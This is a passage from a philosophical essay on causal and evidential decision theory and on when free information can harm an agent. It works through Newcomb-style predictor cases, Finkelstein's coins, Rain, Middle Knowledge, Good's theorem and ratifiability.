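Now the Yankees bet is better only if r is below 1/3. If she is confident that she will back the Yankees, she should switch to the Red Sox, but once she is confident that she will back the Red Sox, she should switch back. This instability is a known difficulty for causal decision theory.

Arntzenius's figure of 0.9 is correct for an agent who initially thinks she is equally likely to make either bet. Whether she is told that she will win or that she will lose, her credence in a Yankees win stays at 0.9, so at first she prefers to bet on the Yankees. But if she is told that she will lose, this preference disappears as she becomes confident that she will bet on them.

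She also cannot use the announcement to pick the winning team. Suppose she plans to back the Yankees if she hears that she will win and the Red Sox if she hears that she will lose. If the Red Sox are going to win, the predictor cannot tell her anything true. If he says she will win, she will back the Yankees and lose, and if he says she will lose, she will back the Red Sox and win. He can be right in every game if she backs the same team whatever he says. A causal agent who always backs the Yankees averages 0.7 with or without the announcement, so she has no reason to pay to avoid it.

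### Which bets should be averaged?

Arntzenius uses the case to answer the argument that evidential agents must be right about Newcomb's problem because they end up richer. In the baseball case, causal agents, who keep betting on the Yankees, foreseeably end up richer. He concludes that an argument from foreseeable wealth cannot decide between the theories.

Ahmed and Huw Price replied to Arntzenius in 2012. They accept that a strategy is rational if everyone knows that it does better on average, so they have to explain why this does not favour the causal bettor. One of their objections is that Arntzenius averages over the wrong set of bets. *Why ain'cha rich?*, by Schwarz, reports the version in Ahmed's 2014 book, on which we should judge what is foreseeable by the evidence the agent has when she chooses. The evidential choice, backing the Red Sox, then does better whether bettors have heard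 that they will win or that they will lose. Among those who have heard that they will win, Red Sox backers make 2 and Yankees backers make 1. Among those who have heard that they will lose, Red Sox backers lose 1 and Yankees backers lose 2.

Schwarz objects that this way of grouping the bets already assumes evidential decision theory. He would group people by the facts outside their control, here which team wins, but he admits that he has no neutral argument for doing so. He thinks arguments from wealth always beg the question.

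Even if Ahmed and Price are right about which bet Mary should make after the announcement, she should still prefer not to hear it. When she decides whether to listen, her evidence does not yet include the announcement, so by their own standard she should average over all the games. She then expects −0.7 if she listens and 0.7 if she does not. She would therefore pay 1 to avoid the announcement and average −0.3, while a causal agent who always backed the Yankees would listen and average 0.7.

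### Is foreknowledge a new problem?

The predictor may know what will happen because he can see the future. Gallow calls knowledge of future events foreknowledge if those events cause it, and he imagines an oracle who supplies it. Foreknowledge can be ordinary free information. In one of his examples, a bet on a fair coin costs $50 and pays $150 if the coin lands heads. Without the oracle, the agent's expected gain from betting is $25. If the oracle will first tell her how the coin will land, she can choose to bet only if she learns it will land heads, which raises her expected gain to $50.

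According to some versions of causal decision theory, she should still bet after the oracle has said "tails", because the chance of heads is still one half. To avoid this, Gallow holds fixed how the coin lands when considering what would happen if she bet, since her bet doesn't influence the coin. This has the same effect as including the result in the causal state, which is how Skyrms's condition on chances can hold here.

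Another example is closer to Mary's. Santa has left one gift for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other contains coal. You can put a sticker on either gift, and the oracle says that the gift you put it on contains the toy. An evidential agent who wants the toy puts the sticker on her own gift. Gallow says that a causal agent has no reason to, since the sticker cannot move the toy. Mary is also told that her choice will match something she cannot influence, and she backs the Red Sox as if her bet could help them win.

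When Mary is told that she will lose, she still does not know that she would lose whichever team she backed. If she backs the Red Sox and loses, the Yankees have won, and backing them would have paid 1. Gallow warns against the fatalistic mistake of thinking that she will lose anyway and may as well lose 1 instead of 2.

Gallow faults causal decision theory because its advice can depend on what the agent expects to do, but he finds the same fault in cases without foreknowledge. In one, Death has predicted which of two cities the agent will visit and is waiting for her there, so each city looks safer once she expects to go to the other. A bettor who follows causal decision theory and hears that she will lose is in the same position. Gallow therefore seems right that the choice itself is not a new kind of problem. But the news can still be unwelcome, because it replaces an easy bet with an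 unstable choice.

Gallow's story of a pauper shows that foreknowledge can also hurt an evidential agent when the stakes are more familiar. The pauper must go into battle, and he can spend his life savings on armour that would raise his chance of survival from 10 to 90 percent. Survival is worth 10 to him and his savings are worth 1. Buying the armour is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and going without is worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. In Gallow's version, an oracle tells him that he will survive. Suppose instead that she will tell him whether he will survive. An evidential pauper would keep his savings after either report, so he expects only 2 if he hears it, and he would give up as much as 7 to avoid hearing it.

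Some revised causal theories would also make the announcement harmful. Gallow describes a proposal by Christopher Hitchcock, on which the agent first works out what each act would bring about and only then takes the foreknowledge into account. Under this rule, she should put the sticker on her own gift and, in the baseball case, bet on the Red Sox after either announcement. She would therefore want to avoid the announcement as much as Mary does.

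Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, thinks that foreknowledge is a problem for Lewis's causal theory. Lewis lets evidence from a crystal ball override known chances when an agent sets her credences, and Price argues that in some decisions this amounts to recommending evidential decision theory. He proposes tying beliefs about causation more closely to the evidence that acts provide, so that causal and evidential decision theory agree even in the most supernatural cases. If this extends to Mary's case, a causal agent would also back the Red Sox after the announcement, but under both theories, Mary should not listen to it.

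### Does the case refute Good's theorem?

The announcement costs nothing and changes neither the game nor the payoffs, so it is free information. Good's theorem does not cover it, however, because the proof assumes that the probability of learning any given thing is the same whichever act the agent chooses. The probability of hearing "you will win" is 0.9 if Mary backs the Yankees and 0.1 if she backs the Red Sox. For an evidential agent, independence fails here in the same way as in Newcomb's box. The case therefore refutes only the broader claim that free information can never be bad for such an agent.

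For a causal agent, the answer depends on how the predictor knows whether her bet will win. If he sees the future, her bet helps to cause the announcement, which violates Schwarz's condition that her choices must not influence which lesson is true. If he works from present facts about her and the teams, her bet is only evidence of what he said, as in Newcomb's problem. The remaining difficulty is that her decision is unstable after she hears that she will lose.

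Critics of evidential decision theory have better examples than the baseball case, in which an agent who refuses the information is, oddly, refusing a report about her own future success. Wells, who calls Arntzenius's argument "ingenious" but "subtly unsound", avoids this feature in his own example. His agent can refuse to look at a light that was set before she chose.

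## Finkelstein's coins: why a causal agent may decline to look

The only causal agent so far to decline free information is the anxious patient, who refused a gene test because asking for one was a symptom of the gene. Maher's own example of such a refusal involves a bet on a coin.

In Dziurosz-Serafinowicz's simplified version, a psychologist, Professor Finkelstein, shows the agent two opaque boxes, one black and one white, with a quarter in each. She can bet that the quarter in the black box lies heads up. If she wins, she gets both quarters, and if she loses, she pays $1. Before she decides whether to bet, she may look in the white box but not the black one. Finkelstein has already predicted whether she will look, and if he expected her to, he left the quarter in the black box heads up.

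Looking in the white box is evidence that the coin in the black box lies heads up, though it can't turn that coin over. Once the agent knows whether she looked and what she saw, her decision to bet gives her no further evidence about the black-box coin.

### She will bet whatever she sees

The original story does not specify every number, so this example uses invented ones. Finkelstein leaves the black-box coin heads up if he expects the agent to look and tails up if he expects her not to. His predictions are 90 percent accurate whether she looks or not. The coin in the white box matches the coin in the black box 70 percent of the time, whichever way the black-box coin lies. The agent thinks she is as likely to look as not, so her credence that the black-box coin is heads is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

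A win of 50 cents counts as 1 and a loss of $1 as −2. If her credence in heads is p, the bet is worth p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2, so she should bet only if p is above 2/3.

Deciding to look raises her credence in heads from 0.5 to 0.9 before she has seen anything. The table shows how she then divides her credence among the four combinations.

| | White coin heads | White coin tails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
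| Black coin heads | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.9 |
| Black coin tails | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.1 |

If the white coin is heads, her credence that the black one is heads rises to 0.63 / 0.66, or about 0.95. If the white coin is tails, her credence falls only to 0.27 / 0.34, or about 0.79. Both figures are above 2/3, so she will bet either way. If she doesn't look, her credence in heads will be 0.1 and she will not bet.

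She can foresee all of this. By her present credences, her two options have these causal values:

U(look) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5

U(do not look) = 0

A causal agent therefore declines to look, and she would pay up to 25 cents for the privilege.

### How strong the symptom has to be

A causal agent may choose to look even when looking is symptomatic. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz describes a case in which Finkelstein is only 60 percent reliable. The agent's credence in heads will be 0.8 if she sees heads in the white box and 0.4 if she sees tails, so she will bet only after seeing heads. The causal value of looking is about 0.083, compared with 0 for not looking, so she looks.

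In the constructed version, she declines to look only if Finkelstein's accuracy is above about 82 percent. Below that, seeing tails in the white box would stop her from betting, and looking is worth 0.05.

A more informative white coin would also change her mind about looking. If Finkelstein stays at 90 percent but the coins match 85 percent of the time instead of 70, the agent's credence in heads after seeing tails would be about 0.61, too low for a bet. Looking would then be worth 0.5 × 0.85 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.15 × (−2) = 0.275. Better evidence makes looking worthwhile here, unlike in Newcomb's problem, where better light made it harmful for an evidential agent to glimpse the inside of the box. This is because the better evidence from the white coin can outweigh what the agent learned from her own decision to look.

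Her answer also depends on how likely she thinks she is to look. If her credence that she will look is above about 0.71, her credence in heads is above 2/3, and looking and then betting has positive causal value. The figure of 0.5 applies to someone who has not made up her mind.

### The same bet, judged at two times

The agent's earlier and later selves disagree about one part of the bet. This table splits the bet's value by what the white coin shows.

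| Value of betting | White coin heads | White coin tails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By her credences before deciding | 0.05 | −0.55 | −0.5 |
| By her credences once she has decided to look | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.7 |

Both before and after looking, she favours betting if the white coin is heads. If it is tails, she will want to bet after looking, but beforehand she wishes she wouldn't. She expects to lose 0.55 from betting if it is tails, which outweighs the 0.05 she expects to gain from betting if it is heads.

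The causal agent trusts her later beliefs, unlike Ulysses, who distrusted what he would believe after hearing the sirens. Reflection holds in this case. If someone told her now that her credence in heads would end at 0.95, her credence would become 0.95 at once, because she could end there only by looking and seeing heads. She worries about the effect of looking. She now has a credence of one half that the black-box coin lies tails up. If it does, and she were to look, she would still become confident that it was heads, and she would bet on it and lose.

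So her later confidence is good evidence about the coin, yet she has a reason not to bring that confidence about. This could not happen in Savage's framework, where the decision to look is not itself evidence about the coin.

### The evidential agent looks

An evidential agent makes the opposite choice. She weighs the coin's position by her credences given that she looks:

V(look) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7

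V(do not look) = 0

She looks and bets regardless of what she sees. She judges the white coin the same way before and after looking, because she uses the figure of 0.9 from the start.

But the evidential agent values looking only because people who look usually have a black-box coin that lies heads up. Information about the white coin has no value to her, since she would make the same choice after either result. She would value opening an empty white box just as much, provided that Finkelstein's predictions were about who would open it.

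Those people do end up richer, gaining 0.7 on average, while the people who decline get nothing. The causal theorist can answer, as in Newcomb's problem, that the people who declined never had the same opportunity. The black-box coin was tails for 90% of them, so they would have lost an average of 1.7 each if they had looked and then bet.

Unlike the causal agent in front of Newcomb's boxes, however, this one is also at odds with her own later judgement.

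### Advice against its own later use

According to Maher, when a symptomatic act might influence later choices through the evidence it provides, causal decision theory may initially recommend against its own use for those choices. The agent in the example would prefer that their later self follow some other rule.

She would like her later self to take account of the white coin and ignore the fact that she looked. Her credence in heads would then be 0.7 after seeing heads and 0.3 after seeing tails, so she would bet only after seeing heads. She would have the same credences if the lid of the white box had fallen open by accident before she decided anything.

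This is an awkward thing for her to want, since Good used his theorem to defend the principle of total evidence. Here a causal agent judges, before looking, that she would be better off if her later self ignored a relevant piece of evidence. Her later self would have no reason to ignore it, because the fact that she looked is evidence about where the coin lies.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the independence of acts and states and dynamic consistency as separate requirements of Good's theorem. An agent is dynamically consistent if, when the time comes, she still wants to carry out the plan she judged best in advance. In Finkelstein's experiment, the agent is dynamically inconsistent because acts and states are not independent. Her decision to look is evidence about the coin, and a causal agent leaves this evidence out when she decides whether to look but includes it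 when she decides whether to bet.

### If she could control the later bet

Maher also proved a positive result. If an agent can control her future choices, causal decision theory never advises her against a cost-free observation.

Suppose the bettor can settle everything now, for instance by leaving instructions with a friend who will place the bet for her. Her options then include the plan of looking and betting only if the white coin is heads. By her present credences, that plan is worth:

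0.5 × 0.7 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 × (−2) = 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05

This is more than the 0 she gets by not looking, so she looks.

The result holds in general because, for any act she might choose without looking, she could instead look and then do that act whatever she saw. The look is free and changes nothing that matters, so by her present credences this plan is worth exactly as much as the act. The best plan that includes looking is therefore worth at least as much as the best act without it. The two are sometimes equal. For example, if her credence that she would look were 0.3, her credence in heads would be 0.34, and betting even after seeing heads would have a negative value. She could still look and never bet, which is worth 0, the same as declining.

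The comparison of plans also shows that Good's formula measures how much looking is worth to an agent who can hold herself to the best plan. For each lesson, the formula uses the act that is best by her present credences. The figure of 52.4 was wrong for the anxious patient only because she could not hold herself to that plan. If she could have arranged to receive the drug only after a positive result, 52.4 would have been correct and she should have asked for the test.

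The arrangement has to be binding. Suppose the bettor looks in the white box and sees tails. The bet is then worth about 0.38 to her, so the theory that recommended the plan now recommends abandoning it, and she will want to tell her friend to ignore the instructions. A resolute agent would keep to her plan without a friend's help, but she would have to turn down a bet she now thinks is good.

A plan can lose its appeal even sooner. Schwarz points out that a plan may have the highest causal value only as long as the agent believes she will not choose it. The bettor's plan includes looking, so the more confident she is that she will carry it out, the more confident she is that the black-box coin is heads. Once her credence that she will look passes about 0.9, looking and betting regardless has a higher causal value than looking and betting only after heads. She should therefore send her instructions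 while she is still undecided, which is an odd requirement for a theory of rational choice. Maher's result still holds, since the new plan also includes looking.

A binding promise did not help the evidential patient at the clinic, but it can help a causal agent, because she doesn't treat the bad news in a test as a reason to avoid it. For her, a symptomatic look does harm only by changing what she does next, and a binding promise can fix that choice in advance.

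### A causal agent who takes one box

Maher also concluded from the conflict between earlier and later choices that causal decision theory may favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem if the agent knows she will use the theory to make her later choices.

Newcomb Insurance, an example of Ahmed's set out in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, shows how a later choice can have this effect. The visible box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take one box and nothing otherwise. After choosing but before learning what is in the opaque box, she must bet on whether the prediction was accurate. Betting that it was accurate wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was inaccurate wins $75 or loses $25. The table gives her total in dollars.

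| | Predicted one box | Predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one, bets "accurate" | 125 | −75 |
| Takes one, bets "inaccurate" | 75 | 75 |
| Takes both, bets "accurate" | 25 | 25 |
| Takes both, bets "inaccurate" | 175 | −25 |

Whichever choice she makes, she will be nearly certain that the predictor foresaw it, so she will bet "accurate". Let s be her credence, before she chooses, that he predicted one box:

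U(one box) = s × 125 + (1 − s) × (−75) = 200s − 75

U(both boxes) = 25

She should take one box if s is above one half. The visible box is empty, so she gives up nothing by leaving it. But even if it contained $10 (a constructed variation), taking both would be worth $35, and she should still take one box if s were above 0.55.

Her reason for taking one box is still causal, not evidential. Her choice can't change the prediction, but it does determine whether the prediction is accurate, and she is about to bet money on that. If the predictor expected her to take one box, taking both would make him wrong and lose her the bet. Her reason does depend on that later bet, which she can't commit herself to making differently.

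This case has the same conflict as Finkelstein's experiment. If she could choose a whole row of the table, she would never choose one in which she bets "accurate". Whatever the predictor expected, taking both boxes and betting "inaccurate" pays $50 more than taking one and betting "accurate", and taking one box and betting "inaccurate" pays $50 more than taking both and betting "accurate". Yet when she makes the choices one at a time, she always bets "accurate".

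Ahmed's example is in one way more puzzling than Maher's, because the agent observes nothing new between her two choices. Schwarz notes that her desires and her beliefs about the world can stay the same. Yet if she had to make both choices at once, she would reject the combination she ends up with when she makes them one at a time.

### Is the conflict a fault?

Schwarz replies that an agent should make the most of what she can control at the time. The better joint result in a prisoner's dilemma gives neither player a reason to cooperate, since neither can bring it about alone. He thinks an agent should treat her future acts like another person's. She can see that a different pair of choices would pay more, but she can't make both choices now.

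In Finkelstein's experiment, this means the bettor is right to decline to look. She would like to look and bet only if she sees heads, but that plan isn't available to her. She can either look and bet regardless of what she sees, or not look, and not looking is better by her present credences.

The reply shows that neither of her choices is a blunder by the standards of causal decision theory, but the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma is less convincing. Two prisoners work against each other because they want different things, whereas the bettor and her later self both want to win the same bet. Her later self also knows more than she does. Schwarz grants that one might expect an agent's plans and choices to agree when her desires stay the same, she updates by conditionalization, and she chooses rationally. He accepts that his preferred version of causal decision theory does not ensure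 this agreement, but denies that this is clearly a flaw.

Other causal theorists have tried to bring the two perspectives together. *A plan-based causal decision theory* (Rothfus 2022) traces a related problem to an awkward difference in how causal theorists value present and future acts, and suggests a version of the theory that removes it. Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* presents a decision in which causal decision theory seems to treat choosing a plan differently from making the same choices one by one, so others can exploit the agent and she ends up poor in the long run. Gallow thinks causal theorists can still avoid the inconsistency if they are more careful about when one decision counts as part of a larger one.

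An agent who finds all this intolerable might consider giving up causal decision theory. Evidential decision theory would remove the conflict over Finkelstein's coins, but she would face it again if someone offered her a look inside Newcomb's box. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that a third theory may not help either. Under the assumptions about belief that make both causal and evidential decision theory dynamically inconsistent, every decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates has a similar problem.

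## The weather and the sealed note: cases where both theories decline

Only the evidential agent avoided looking in Newcomb's box, and only the causal agent avoided looking at Finkelstein's coin. Schwarz describes two cases, Rain and Middle Knowledge, in which both agents decline free information, so switching theories would not help.

### Checking for rain

In Rain, the agent must take either a black box or a white box, and she may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has already forecast whether she will look and filled the boxes accordingly. The table gives the payoffs in dollars.

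| | He expected her to check | He expected her not to check |
|---|---|---|
| Take the black box | 1 | 0 |
| Take the white box | 0 | 2 |

Her credence that he expected her to check is 0.5. If she checks, she will become confident that he expected it, and she will take the black box. If she does not check, she will become confident that he expected that, and she will take the white one. A causal agent foresees this but weighs the contents of the boxes by her present credence:

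U(check) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

U(do not check) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1

An evidential agent evaluates each option using her credences conditional on choosing it. If the predictor is almost never wrong, checking is worth about 1 to her and not checking about 2, so she also declines to check.

The weather has nothing to do with the boxes. If a radio announced it before she had decided anything, she could ignore it and lose nothing. Good's formula gives the information a value of zero, since the white box is worth 1 to her both now and after either report. The whole loss comes from the act of checking, since she would take the black box even if she looked out and fog hid the street.

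The two theories decline for different reasons, as a constructed extension with a less reliable predictor shows. Suppose the predictor is right 60 percent of the time. After checking, an agent would value the black box at 0.6 and the white one at 0.8, so she would take the white box whether or not she had checked. A causal agent is then indifferent to checking, because it no longer changes which box she takes. An evidential agent still declines, because checking is worth 0.8 to her and not checking is worth 1.2. For her, checking is bad news about the $2 prize whenever the predictor is better than chance.

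With the prizes swapped, a near-perfect predictor put $2 in the black box if he expected the agent to check the weather and $1 in the white box if he did not. Both agents now check. By the causal agent's present credences, the black box has an expected value of $1 and the white box $0.50. But if she did not check, she would become confident that the money was in the white box and would take that one. She would pay up to 50 cents to look at weather she has no interest in, because not looking would lead her to take the box she now expects to be worth less.

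### Choosing without reading the note

In Middle Knowledge, the agent again chooses between a black box and a white one, with no evidence that favours either. A psychologist has worked out which box she would take in that situation, and has put $1 in that box and nothing in the other. Someone else has seen where the money is, without the psychologist's knowledge, and hands her a note that names the box. She is 90 percent confident that the note is correct.

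If she reads the note, she will take the box it names, which is worth 0.90 to her. If she doesn't, she will pick a box for no particular reason, and that box will contain the dollar. Not reading the note is worth 1, so she should not read it.

An evidential agent who has not read the note values each box at 1, because taking a box is conclusive evidence that the money is in it. A causal agent values each box at 0.5, because she thinks the money is equally likely to be in either and taking a box does not affect where it is, yet she values the choice between them at 1. The table shows how this is possible.

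| | She would take black unprompted | She would take white unprompted | Causal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the black box | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Take the white box | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Choose without reading | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Read the note and follow it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

To value the black box as a fixed act, she supposes that she takes it even if she is disposed to take the white one. But if she leaves the note unread, her disposition will determine which box she takes, and the psychologist put the money in the box she is disposed to take. She is therefore already certain to take the box with the money, and following the note would make her less likely to do so.

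The gap is easier to see in an earlier version of the case. In *A plan you shouldn't follow (even if you think you will)*, Schwarz adds a door on the left that leads to a certain $7. The door on the right leads to the two boxes, one of which contains $10. Going right and taking the black box is worth $5, and so is going right and taking the white one, so the best fully specified plan is to go left. But Schwarz supposes that some mechanism below the level of her reasoning, perhaps one sensitive to room temperature, would break the tie between the boxes, and that the psychologist knows how it works. If she went right, she would therefore almost certainly get $10. He notes that going left would no longer be the best plan if she could also consider the unspecific plan of going right and leaving the choice of box open.

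Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, calls a case "bizarre" if the agent cannot tell how she would continue and leaving this open has a higher causal value than any particular continuation. Such cases need someone who can foresee a choice that the agent herself cannot. If the psychologist were right only 80 percent of the time, leaving the note unread would be worth 0.8, and she should read it. The note would also be harmless if she had already noticed that she was about to take the black box, because she would then be sure that the money was there and would take that box whatever she read.

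### The proof with suppositions

To find out what Good's theorem requires, Schwarz rebuilds its proof using suppositions. Here c[A] stands for the agent's credences on the supposition that she does A. In evidential decision theory, supposing an act means conditionalizing on it. In causal decision theory, it means asking what would happen if she did it, so her credences about the past stay the same. In both theories the value of an act A is Σₒ c[A](O) × V(O), where each outcome O settles everything she cares about.

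Let N be choosing without looking and L be looking first. If there are several items in the brackets, she takes them in order. For example, c[L, E, A] means that she supposes that she looks, conditionalizes on the lesson E, and then supposes that she does A. The values of the two options are:

N = maxₐ Σₑ c[N, A](E) × Σₒ c[N, A](O given E) × V(O)

L = Σₑ c[L](E) × maxₐ Σₒ c[L, E, A](O) × V(O)

As in Good's proof, N is the maximum of an average and L is an average of maxima, so L is never less than N if both use the same figures. Two conditions ensure this, for every act, lesson and outcome:

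Same lessons: c[N, A](E) = c[L](E)

Same outcomes: c[N, A](O given E) = c[L, E, A](O)

For evidential decision theory, these are the two conditions already applied to Newcomb's box.

The formulas also assume, as mentioned earlier, that the agent will update and choose rationally, that choosing without looking is worth as much as the best single act, and that the lesson is all she learns. Her basic desires must also stay the same, and the possible lessons must form a partition.

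Schwarz thinks that realistic learning never meets this last requirement. When someone looks out of the window, her full lesson is either "it is raining and I have seen that it is" or "it is dry and I have seen that it is". Both are false if she never looks, so they do not cover every possibility.

In Middle Knowledge, the causal formula for N is wrong. It values not reading the note at 0.5, the value of the best single box, but the correct value is 1. Both conditions hold, so the proof would imply that the agent should read the note, when the agent should leave it unread.

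The evidential formula for N gives the correct value of 1, but both conditions fail. The note names the black box with probability 0.9 if she takes that box without reading, and with probability 0.5 if she reads. When the note names the white box, taking the black box is worth 1 if she has not read the note and 0.1 if she has.

### Where the proof fails in Rain

Schwarz says that Rain violates the same-lessons condition, which for a causal agent means that her choices must not influence which lesson is true. But the possible lessons are that it is raining and that it is dry, and neither looking out of the window nor taking a box affects the weather. If her credence in rain is 0.3, it remains 0.3 on the supposition that she looks or that she takes the white box without looking.

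The same-outcomes condition holds as well. On either supposition, her credence that the white box contains $2 is 0.5, whatever the weather.

The formulas therefore give checking and not checking the same value, 1. The value for checking is wrong because the formula assumes that she will take the box that is best by the credences in the supposition. There, the predictor is still equally likely to have expected her to check or not to check, so the white box is best. But once she has looked out of the window, she will conditionalize on having checked and become confident that he expected it. She will then take the black box, which is worth only 0.5 by her present credences.

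Making her checking part of the lesson would not save Schwarz's diagnosis. The same-lessons condition would then fail, because she cannot learn "it is raining and I have seen that it is" without looking. But the formula for L would still be wrong. Within the supposition that she checks, she is already certain that she checks, so conditionalizing on it again changes nothing, and the formula still implies that she takes the white box.

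The formula that gave the correct value for the anxious patient's test avoids this mistake because it uses the act she will actually choose after each thing she might learn. In Rain, that act is taking the black box whatever the weather, and the formula gives 0.5. The patient and Finkelstein's bettor declined for the same reason, which Maher had already identified.

In April 2026, an anonymous commenter on Schwarz's post asked whether the formula for L inherits every problem with the formula for N. The commenter suggested that the formula for N is the special case with only one possible lesson, and this seems right. With the prizes swapped, the formula assigns a value of 1 to not checking, because it assumes the agent takes the black box. She would actually take the white one, which is worth 0.5.

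For an evidential agent, supposing that she checks already means conditionalizing on checking, so the formula for L correctly predicts her later choice. The same-outcomes condition fails instead, because the white box almost certainly contains $2 if she takes it without checking and is almost certainly empty if she takes it after checking.

Suppose she could check the weather and then forget that she had. Her credence about the prediction would return to 0.5, and she would take the white box. A causal agent would no longer object to checking, because her worry was about what she would do once she knew that she had checked. Checking would now be worth 1, the same as not checking. An evidential agent worries about what checking indicates, which forgetting would not change. She would object even more, because checking would now be worth about 0.

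Both theories decline free information in these cases because of a dependence between acts and states. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* credits Teddy Seidenfeld's 2009 work with identifying this dependence as a separate reason Good's theorem can fail.

### Is looking out of the window free?

A defender of the theorem might object that looking is not free when someone has arranged a smaller prize for people who look. This would be right if a sensor at the window controlled what went into the boxes after the agent had decided whether to look. Looking would then cost her a dollar under both theories, just as being informed could leave her worse off if a rival reacted to it.

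But checking the weather is free by Ahmed and Salow's definition. The predictor filled the boxes beforehand, so checking changes neither their contents nor the payoffs of later acts.

A causal agent never checks with the sensor, but with the predictor she checks if her credence that he expected her to check is above 2/3, because the black box is then the better one to end up with.

An evidential agent assigns about the same values in both versions, so she might insist that the predictor has made looking no longer free. But if looking stops being free whenever something lowers its evidential value, the theorem implies only that she should look unless looking would make her prospects worse. The same is true of any option, so the theorem gives her no particular reason to seek information.

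The objection does not apply to Middle Knowledge, because the psychologist does not know about the note and so cannot have placed the money according to whether she would read it. Ahmed and Salow do exclude opportunity costs, but reading the note does not impose one merely because she can no longer choose unprompted. Looking before a choice always means giving up the opportunity to make that choice without having looked, so if this counted as a cost, no information would be free. Middle Knowledge is therefore the harder of the two cases to dismiss.

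### Performing an experiment and learning its result

Looking can involve both doing something and finding something out, and it helps to separate the two. Pruss (2026), in *Extending Good's Theorem to experiments and not just observations*, imagines someone who may bet on a coin she considers equally likely to be fair or double-headed. In one version, she can hear how the previous toss landed. In the other, she can have someone toss the coin once more and tell her the result.

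Suppose the bet wins 1 on heads and loses 4 on tails (invented stakes). Her credence in heads is 0.75, so the bet is worth −0.25 and she should decline it. If she first learns that a toss landed heads, her credence rises to 5/6 and the bet is worth 1/6. If she learns that it landed tails, she knows that the coin is fair and declines the bet. The information is worth 0.75 × 1/6 = 0.125, whether it comes from the previous toss or an extra one.

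Good's theorem covers only the report of the previous toss, which landed one way or the other even if she declines to hear about it. If she declines the extra toss, it has no result. Pruss holds that in an indeterministic world there is also no fact about how it would have landed. An experiment can also change what she is betting on. If she can bet that a car has more than ten gallons of fuel, starting the engine to read the gauge uses some of the fuel, just as lighting the match in Skyrms's example uses up the match.

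Pruss extends the theorem by adding a middle option, in which the agent performs the experiment but does not learn the result. He then makes three assumptions. The table lists them and shows which hold in Schwarz's cases when the expected payoffs are conditional on what the agent does.

| Assumption | Rain | Middle Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Performing the experiment without learning the result does not change the expected payoff of any bet | Fails | Holds |
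| Given the result, learning it does not change the expected payoff of any bet | Holds | Fails |
| Learning the result does not change the probability of any result | Holds | Holds |

If all three hold, performing the experiment without learning the result is exactly as good as not performing it. Good's theorem then implies that performing it and learning the result is at least as good. Pruss restricts this argument to cases unlike Newcomb's problem, so neither of Schwarz's cases refutes it.

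His assumptions still help show how the two cases differ. In Rain, the agent could look out into fog and learn nothing about the weather, yet the act of looking would alone make it very likely that the white box was empty. In Middle Knowledge, she could accept the note and keep it folded without any loss. Reading it harms her because her choice then follows the note and is no longer evidence of where the psychologist put the money.

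The middle option may not always exist. Pruss gives the example of a quantum experiment in which observing the system makes it collapse into a definite state, so nobody could perform the experiment without observing the result. He would bet at even odds that this is only a technical problem for his argument, but he allows that it might be a deep one.

The rain case is a more ordinary example of the same difficulty. The agent can look out of the window without learning the weather, but she can hardly do so without learning that she looked. Pruss (2026) points out in *The epistemic value of experiments* that declining to look is informative too. He imagines someone who is 75 percent likely to look at a coin on the ground. If she looks, she gains one bit of information about the coin and about 0.4 bits about herself. If she doesn't, she gains −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits, all about herself (his post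 gives this figure as 4). If she only wanted as many bits as possible, she should not look.

In Rain, the agent likewise becomes confident about what the predictor expected whether or not she checks, so she will no longer have her current credence of 0.5 when she chooses a box.

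## Taking one's own choice into account: ratifiability and deliberation

Some decision theorists think an agent should consider, before she chooses, what her choice will reveal. She can check whether each option is ratifiable, meaning that it would still be the best one if she were certain she had chosen it.

Write U(B supposing A) for the causal value of B by the credences the agent has conditional on choosing A:

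U(B supposing A) = Σₖ c(K given A) × V(B & K)

An option is ratifiable if, supposing that the agent chooses it, no alternative has a higher value. In Newcomb's problem, supposing that the agent takes one box, her credence that the million is there is 0.99. Taking one box is then worth 990,000 and taking both is worth 991,000, so taking one box is not ratifiable. Supposing that she takes both, taking one box is worth 10,000 and taking both is worth 11,000, so taking both is ratifiable.

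Richard Jeffrey introduced ratifiability in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision* to deal with Newcomb's problem within his evidential theory. In *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Skyrms points out that the definition requires states that the agent's acts cannot influence. An agent who has identified those states can find the best act more simply by calculating causal values.

Causal theorists also use the idea of ratifiability. Andy Egan imagines someone, here called Johnny, who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Arntzenius gives pressing it a value of 10 if Johnny is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing it a value of 0. Johnny's credence that he is a psychopath is only 0.01, so pressing has a causal value of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9. But he thinks hardly anyone except a psychopath would press the button, so his credence that he is one, given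 that he presses it, is 0.9. Supposing that he presses it, pressing is worth −89, which is less than the 0 for not pressing, so pressing is not ratifiable.

Principled ratificationism forbids every option that is not ratifiable. It forbids Johnny both to press the button and to leave it alone, so he has no permissible option. Leaving it alone is forbidden because, given that he does not press, Johnny is certain that he is not a psychopath, and on that supposition pressing is worth 10. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz acknowledges this difficulty but argues that the rule has an advantage over ordinary causal decision theory when the choice is whether to take free information.

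### Why a symptomatic look is ratifiable

His main result is that looking is always ratifiable, even if it is a symptom of the causal state, provided that the terminal acts are not symptoms of it. The proof is Good's proof with every credence conditional on looking.

Let B be the terminal act that the agent would choose if she did not look. Supposing that she looks, her two options have these values:

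U(look supposing look) = Σₑ c(E given look) × maxₐ Σₖ c(K given look & E) × V(A & K)

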